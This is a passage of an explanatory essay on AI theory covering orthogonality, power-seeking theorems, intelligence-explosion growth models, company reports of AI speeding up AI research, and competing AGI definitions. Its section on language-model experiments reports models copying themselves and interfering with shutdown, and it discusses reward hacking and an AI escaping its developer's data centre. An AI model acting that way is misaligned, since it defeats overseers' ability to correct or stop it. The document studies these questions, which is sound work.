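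Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal:

- **It cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything that people can.
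- **It can reflect on them but doesn't.** He leaves this open and suspects that the answer depends on the design.
- **It reflects on them but doesn't change them.** He expects this in nearly all cases.
- **It changes its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The argument depends mostly on the third case, in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch only if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, it would agree to switch if a more powerful AI captured it and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changed its goal, and to destroy every paperclip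 it found if it didn't.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not rise above its narrow values. Häggström answered that the goal of a system that did so had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If "utility" means games won, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, and a more intelligent system is less likely to believe false statements. If "negative utility" instead means breaking the Ten Commandments, the program can conclude that killing everyone would break them and still do it, because obeying the Commandments isn't one of its goals.

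Häggström admits that his reasoning fails in one case, where there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and points out that even if they did, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, for example, a perfectly moral AI might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

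*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has since challenged one of Häggström's steps, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent that let its goal lapse would not be making a mistake in reasoning. This objection matters more for loosely organised systems whose goals might drift than for Häggström's paperclip-maker, which chooses every action, including changes to itself, by how many paperclips it expects to result.

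Häggström's argument is stronger, because the goal definition can support both premises, as long as the environments it covers include other people. An agent that was far better than we are at achieving goals in such environments would be hard to control, and the definition does not specify what its goal is. Müller and Cannon are right that this ability must be broad, but an agent can have it without questioning its own goals.

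The repaired argument is valid but weak, since the orthogonality thesis means only that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply every combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to build. Müller and Cannon's comparison with people therefore still raises the useful empirical question of whether the training that makes a system broadly capable also tends to make it reconsider its goals.

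### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines Häggström's exception more closely. The exception depends partly on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If both views are correct, it might seem that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then want to do it.

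Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict how anyone will behave. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They would say that the professor's statements are not genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

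The philosopher Railton raises a different objection. He suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If so, highly capable systems might usually turn out moral, even if capability doesn't guarantee it. Dung answers that in reinforcement learning, a system can become excellent at getting almost any reward its developers specify, including a pointless one. For example, video-game AIs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended.

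That evidence is strongest for systems that learn a narrow task from rewards alone. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If they couldn't, having that ability would limit which goals a superintelligence could have.

### A proof that most rewards favour keeping options open

Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence relies on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of instrumental convergence for simplified environments. In the paper, an environment is a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number.

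Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it stays on and can settle in the library, the workshop or the garden. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in one of 24 possible orders.

| Final state with the highest reward | Best choice at the fork | Number of orders |
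|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Left | 6 |
| Library | Right | 6 |
| Workshop | Right | 6 |
| Garden | Right | 6 |

Going right is best in 18 of the 24 orders, whatever the particular reward values are. Whenever shutting down has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the library's, the workshop's or the garden's produces a reward function that favours going right. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to define "most". They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each action.

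"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average over reward functions of the best result the agent can get from there. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. A state where the agent can choose among three rooms has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random draws.

Power-seeking doesn't follow from these definitions alone. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is best only a third of the time because it is a detour. Power-seeking follows only if the environment has the right symmetries and the agent is good at getting rewards.

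Their proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which state it is in. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues also chose to count every shuffled reward function equally, though they point out that developers usually try to specify a good one. They say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

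*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of perfect choices. It extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. This covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of the outcomes. The extension makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which rarely act optimally, but it still relies on counting possible settings rather than predicting which ones developers will use.

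The result also depends on which outcomes are available, because staying on tends to be best only when it gives the agent more endings to choose from. If the robot at the fork could finish any one of five jobs before shutting down, and cared which one it finished, the left branch would have five possible endings and the right branch three. Going left would then be best for five-eighths of the shuffled reward functions, even though it always ends in shutdown.

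### From staying switched on to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) challenges attempts to support the power-seeking argument with formal results. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the argument needs a stronger version of instrumental convergence than any of the leading defences establishes.

In the fork example, a robot that goes right keeps three rooms to choose from and takes nothing from anyone. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would seek so much power that people lost control of their future, and that they would do so despite the risks of trying. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. *Will artificial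 agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may have little predictive value.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow traces part of the problem to an ambiguity in saying that an agent "has an incentive" to get something. It may mean that having it would help, or that trying to get it would be sensible. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few of them try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first.

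Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Whether buying a van promotes the goal of delivering the milk on time, for example, depends on the alternative. It might raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with setting out at once on foot.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one brings more money or computing power. But with three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice, and Gallow finds three such biases.

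Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes mixes some that Sia likes with some it dislikes, so its overall value is seldom extreme. A predictable option is more likely to be either the best or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three options, the chances of being the best are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

In many situations Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Sia may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible results. Two of them involve keeping its desires, so if Sia is equally likely to favour any of the three, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

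The third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia must take one of five prizes, offered one at a time, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it will usually wait. This resembles the result Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow shows that it differs from a bias towards survival. In one game, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if it lives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires would favour it more often than the safe option.

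Gallow concludes that the biases give weak support at best to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An outcome can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that nobody builds AI with random desires. A company might tell an agent to make as much profit as possible, and more money, computing power and influence nearly always help with that. This is a good reply, but in making it they give up the claim that almost any goal would lead to power-seeking. The risk then depends on which goals developers choose and which ones training produces, and many of those are closer to fetching milk than to maximizing profit.

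Another reply is that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so it depends on the agent's desires. That answer seems incomplete, because an agent that can do in a minute what would take a person a year loses less time on the way to almost any goal, and its plans are less likely to fail. Greater ability therefore makes power worth seeking for more goals, though it cannot do so for every goal.

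### A definition with power-seeking built in

Power-seeking does follow from some definitions of intelligence. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a link between intelligent behaviour and keeping future options open. They wrote it as a force:

F = T × ∇S

- S is a measure of how many different paths the system could follow from its present state within a set time, with more weight on variety than on any single path.
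- ∇S is the direction in which S increases fastest.
- T sets how strongly the system is pushed in that direction.

In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, from where it could go anywhere, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. Nobody had specified balancing as a goal, but an upright pole can move into many other positions more easily than a hanging one.

If intelligence means keeping as many future options open as possible, intelligent systems seek power almost by definition. But this is a poor definition because it conflicts with how people use the word. A surgeon who starts an operation gives up other uses of that time, and a chess player who delivers checkmate ends the game. Both may be acting intelligently because they use their options to get something they want. Keeping options open is still a good strategy for many goals, since it helps when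 an agent doesn't yet know what it will need.

A related measure, empowerment, has a similar problem. In a simple environment without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a given number of steps, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and that two positions can get the same score even when one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. They instead define power by how well an agent could achieve various goals, which leaves open whether an intelligent agent would seek it.

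Gallow warns that defining power too broadly has the opposite defect. If "power" means any ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is always useful. But free birthday candles are always useful in the same sense, and that is no reason to conclude that superintelligent machines will collect them.

### Looking for instrumental behaviour in language models

Experiments can test how far these arguments apply to real systems. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compared language models trained directly for results with models trained on people's ratings, and reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. In other experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes to finish a task. These cases show that models can take the kind of step Omohundro described, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

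They also do not explain why a model takes the step. The small model that kept picking up a useless key in a maze, for example, was gathering a resource, which looked like instrumental convergence but was probably a habit learned from games. A model trained on many stories about AI escaping its makers might similarly copy itself out of habit.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by varying whether power would help. They could give a model the same task twice, once when extra computing power would speed up the work and once when it would only cause delay. A model that reasons from its goal should seek the computing power only in the first case, while a model acting out of habit would seek it in both. The distinction matters for safety because better training examples might remove a habit, but an agent that works out for itself that power would help could do so again in a situation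 its training never covered.

### What each definition implies about power

If intelligence is defined as the ability to predict, intelligence alone gives no reason to expect power-seeking. More computing power would improve a system's forecasts, but only a system that acts to improve its forecasts has a reason to acquire it. Someone using this definition should therefore look for power-seeking after a system is trained with reinforcement learning or given a harness, and should not treat a falling log loss as a sign of it.

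Under the goal definition, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice when more power would serve its goal better than the alternatives, and more likely to succeed in getting it. A weak agent might overlook an administrator's password that would help with its task, whereas a strong one would not. But the same ability helps an agent notice when seeking power would be slow, risky or pointless. Greater intelligence makes the agent's behaviour depend more closely on its goal and circumstances, so a threat model has to specify both.

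Under the skill-acquisition definition, gathering resources doesn't count as intelligence, and an efficient learner needs less data than a slow one. But a fast learner with an open-ended goal could find routes to power that its testers hadn't thought of. For example, an agent in an unfamiliar company might work out within a day which manager approves requests without reading them.

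## What would grow in an intelligence explosion?

Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to improve its own program, and each improvement might make it better at finding the next. This is the feedback behind the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good starts from a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at all intellectual work, including designing machines.

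Good's reasoning shows that people would no longer be the best designers, but not how much better each new machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better still, and the gain keeps halving. No later machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and we can't check whether they shrink without specifying what is improving.

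### The assumption that gains stay proportional

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the assumption missing from Good's argument, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine.

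Chalmers considered this "proportionality thesis" the most promising point for critics to attack, and was mildly disappointed when none of the 27 authors who commented on the paper in a special journal issue focused on it. He defended it by pointing out that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This is weak evidence for the thesis, because early computers were not more intelligent than Turing.

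Chalmers also avoids treating intelligence as a single quantity. His argument needs only some capacity, G, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with G. If other capacities loosely follow G, they will grow too. For example, G might be skill at AI research, and the capacity that follows it might be skill at persuading people or planning a war. This is a clear advance on Good's version, but the two claims need separate evidence, because skill at AI research could explode without making AI much more persuasive.

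Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats an intelligence explosion as a question of investment. A system uses mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. The key quantity is the return on that reinvestment. Yudkowsky did not claim to know it, and asked people on each side to write down the returns curve they believed in and test it against history.

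One of his tests is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew for a few million years although brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the benefits of larger brains must have continued to outweigh the energy they used. He infers that the returns were not falling steeply over that range. He also considers a bias in this evidence, since only a species that had benefited from larger brains would be able to discuss the question.

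### Can one mind improve without a better environment?

Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), two years before he published his formula. He argued that intelligence is specialised and tied to a body and an environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for instance, might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. Most of what people can do also depends on books, tools and institutions that no individual could have produced, so a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings. Science already improves itself by producing better instruments for scientists, yet Chollet judged its progress roughly linear despite enormous growth in the number of researchers.

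Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that a specialised brain can cope with much that evolution never prepared it for, since people evolved to hunt and gather but learned to build rockets. He added that the environment can't explain everything, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to build rockets. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and within days played better than any person, without centuries of human teaching.

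The Go example is weaker than it looks because it fits Chollet's point that the environment determines how fast a system can improve. The program could play millions of games against itself because a Go board is easy to simulate. AI research falls between Go and rocketry. Many of its experiments run entirely on computers, but large ones take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

The history of science doesn't settle the dispute either, because scientists' brains stayed much the same while their instruments improved. Chollet's claim that intelligence is specialised also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than he supposed, because in Chalmers's version of the argument, the feedback can run through one specialised skill, as long as that skill is AI research.

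Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the most systematic case against an explosion. He thinks a singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. He chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity, and argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect its growth to accelerate for long. His objections are that good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, chips and electricity are limited, and large increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as they did in chess.

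### A model of the feedback

Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find compared with how quickly AI gets better at finding them. A standard growth model expresses this as:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

- A is AI ability, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it grows per year.
- λ (lambda) describes how much more research gets done as AI improves. Doubling A multiplies the amount of research by 2^λ, so if λ is 1, twice the ability does twice the research. It is lower if AI systems duplicate each other's work or have to queue for computers.
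- β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes. Doubling A divides the percentage gain from a given amount of research by 2^β.
- c is a constant that sets the initial pace.

The model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do most of it, progress depends more on how many people a company hires.

Under this formula, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, that is 0.71 times as long if β = 0.5 and 1.19 times as long if β = 1.25. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

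| Doubling | Months if λ = 1 and β = 0.5 | Months if λ = 1 and β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 6 | 17 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 3 | 24 |
| First ten together | 40 | 295 |

Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times as large, take a little over three years in the first case and nearly 25 in the second. In the first case the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Ability can't become infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then, probably because chips, electricity or possible improvements run out. In the second case ability also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes a year.

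A critic who shows that ideas are getting harder to find hasn't ruled out an explosion, because one can still happen if β is smaller than λ. The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find in fact favours the case for an explosion. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. For progress to have stayed steady, β must have been about a fifth of λ. If chips had been able to do their own research in proportion to their density, and λ had been 1, each doubling would have taken about 0.57 times as long as the last.

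Thorstad's slow steps are a bigger threat to the explosion. Suppose that AI research needs computing power for experiments as much as it needs thinking, so that the amount of research is the square root of computing power times thinking. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the thinking multiplies research by only 1.41, and λ falls from 1 to 0.5. With β still at 0.5, the accelerating case in the table turns into steady growth.

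### What A stands for

Under the prediction definition, A can't be the number of bits a model saves, because log loss has a floor. In the earlier example of a model with a loss of 2.6 bits and a floor of 2.4, research could save at most another 0.2 bits. A could instead be 1 divided by the reducible loss. That ratio has no upper limit and doubles whenever the reducible loss halves. But λ might then be close to zero, since a model that predicts football reports better is not necessarily a better researcher. If λ is zero and β is positive, growth slows down.

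The goal definition makes a high λ more plausible, because improving an AI is a goal that a more capable agent should achieve more often. But Legg and Hutter's score can't serve as A, since it has a maximum. People who forecast an explosion therefore tend to use an open-ended measure, such as how many human researchers' work an AI can do. That makes λ close to 1 almost by construction, at least until computers become scarce. It also means that A measures research output, which could grow a thousandfold without a thousandfold increase in the ability to win elections or run a factory.

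If A is the efficiency of acquiring new skills, progress may depend less on computing power. A researcher that learns as much from one experiment as its predecessor learned from two can manage with half as many computers, so λ need not fall as far when computers are scarce. But no learner can get more information from an experiment than it contains. A lock with 10,000 possible codes may still take 9,999 wrong guesses, however clever the guesser is. As learners approached that limit, β would rise steeply.

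The choice of scale matters even when people agree on which ability to measure. If each doubling of A takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, each doubling of the square root of A takes about half as long as the one before, because the square root doubles only when A quadruples. An ability that doubles every year rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale like Altman's. Brock's objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts therefore applies to claims that AI progress is speeding up, as well as to forecasts that extend straight lines.

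### What AI companies report

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

The 26% alone implies a modest acceleration. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI can bring larger gains only by speeding up the work that people still lead, or by doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

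METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for the combined effect. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

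Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
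2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be greater still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to the calculated figure of ten. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the calculation is right, AI is already an enormous help to researchers, but ten times the work brings only about twice the progress.

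Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that a company about to go public has an interest in appearing to accelerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the best available evidence on whether λ exceeds β.

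The public evidence measures A with an index that combines benchmark scores, so calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that each point on the index represents an equal step. A single increase in pace also doesn't establish a feedback loop, because in an explosion the pace would have to keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but a pair of straight lines fitted those three best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that do not. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A new training method can raise the pace once in this way without AI contributing to the research.

 

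AI agents help more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates their success rates, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

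Agent use is growing much faster than agents' success rate. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the agents' work at list prices has recently doubled about once a month, while their success rate on the shorter tasks took seven months to double. Usage is an input to research, so its growth is weak evidence about A.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. As AI takes over some tasks, the least automatable ones take up more of the researchers' time and hold back the rest. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which corresponds to a lower λ in the model.

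Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

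The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. Both statements may still be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without help, and AI could be contributing a great deal just by keeping the pace steady.

The three companies' reports are good evidence that AI now does a substantial part of AI research. They don't yet show that each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last, and none of them measures whether the models are becoming more efficient learners.

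### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to study such bottlenecks and improve them where possible, so they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

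They also doubt that current measurements capture progress towards self-improving AI, because most tests use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If humans still have to choose what to investigate, λ will stay low however well agents write code. This is the stronger of their two arguments against an imminent explosion, but it could weaken quickly. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

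The argument about institutions concerns what happens after an AI has become more capable. Hospitals and courts can slow its effects on patients and defendants, but an AI company doesn't need their permission to use its models to develop the next one. Institutions could slow that work too, by limiting chips or electricity or by requiring approval for large training runs, but only if someone decides to use them that way.

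How much protection slow institutions give therefore depends on the threat model. An AI that needed to run factories would have to wait for people to build them and put it in charge, whereas one that copied itself out of its developer's data centre would not have to wait for any hospital, court or factory to adopt it.

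## How the definition changes the forecast date

AI that can run a research laboratory may arrive many years before AI that can run a hospital, yet people call either one AGI. When two AGI forecasts differ, the forecasters may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may be predicting different events.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, provides the clearest evidence of how much the choice of event matters. The survey asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

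| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task in a nurse's job, they can presumably do the job, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. The researchers put it 69 years later. By comparison, a year of news that included ChatGPT and GPT-4 had moved the date for every task by only 13 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in a 2016 survey, in which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2061 but expected to wait 122 years for every occupation.

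Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or estimated when machines would be adopted despite instructions not to. The explanations that involve thinking about real jobs seem the most plausible, because it is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than calming a frightened patient before surgery.

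The form of the question also affected the forecast. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed period, such as 20 years. For machines doing every task, the first form led to a forecast of a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second within 34. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

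A clearly defined event doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. The same survey gave even odds that AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. About three years later, OpenAI's system solved one of them in 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

Recent AI forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. These results are a good reason to distrust the later dates in old surveys, but they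 are weaker evidence about hospitals, because the forecasts covered only a short period in which progress was fastest on tasks with checkable answers.

### Four thresholds for AGI

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", so the date depends on what counts as most. An AI that was better than people at every office job but not at any physical job would be AGI in a country where physical work makes up 45% of the value of all work, but not in one where it makes up 55%. The company has also used a looser threshold. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which does not mention work.

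Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework uses several thresholds. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the framework separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well the system performs. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A forecaster who uses the framework has to say which level a date refers to, because the dates for the lowest and highest levels could be decades apart.

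*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It adapts tests designed for people to score ten areas, worth up to 10% each, including knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. A total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The date of AGI under this definition depends on when the slowest of the ten areas reaches full marks, so a straight line through those two totals, which reaches 100% before 2030, would be a poor forecast. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it could not gain more points there. Both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory, and a model that was perfect at everything else would still score only 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and say they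 are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so a system could reach 100% without being able to do most people's jobs.

To meet ARC Prize's threshold, an AI must be able to learn everything that people can learn, and just as efficiently. An AI that outperformed people at every existing job would meet OpenAI's threshold but not this one if it had needed far more experience than a person to learn each job. Such a system might struggle whenever a job changed. An AI that could learn any job as quickly as a person would meet ARC Prize's threshold before it was good enough at the work to meet OpenAI's, though it would soon be able to do the jobs.

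OpenAI's charter fits the goal definition of intelligence and ARC Prize's threshold fits the skill-acquisition definition, while Hendrycks and colleagues mix stored knowledge with the ability to learn. None of the four uses log loss. A log-loss threshold would be easy to set, for example at encoding new text in fewer bits than a person's guesses would need, but an employer or a safety tester could not infer what a system could do from the fact that it passed.

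### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. A few days earlier, Sam Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and was inclined to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026).

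The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also says that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and compares Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and tests in which it has to make coffee, earn a degree or do ordinary jobs. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks, and a system would have to complete at least eight of them.

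Astra could pass some of these tests and fail others even if everyone agreed on what it can do. The coffee test, for example, requires hands, so a brilliant mathematician without them would fail it too. The AGI Society also cautions that the OpenAI system that solved the Millennium Prize problem was a more capable internal model, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check the result. Brockman's claim was about Astra, so the proof cannot fully support it.

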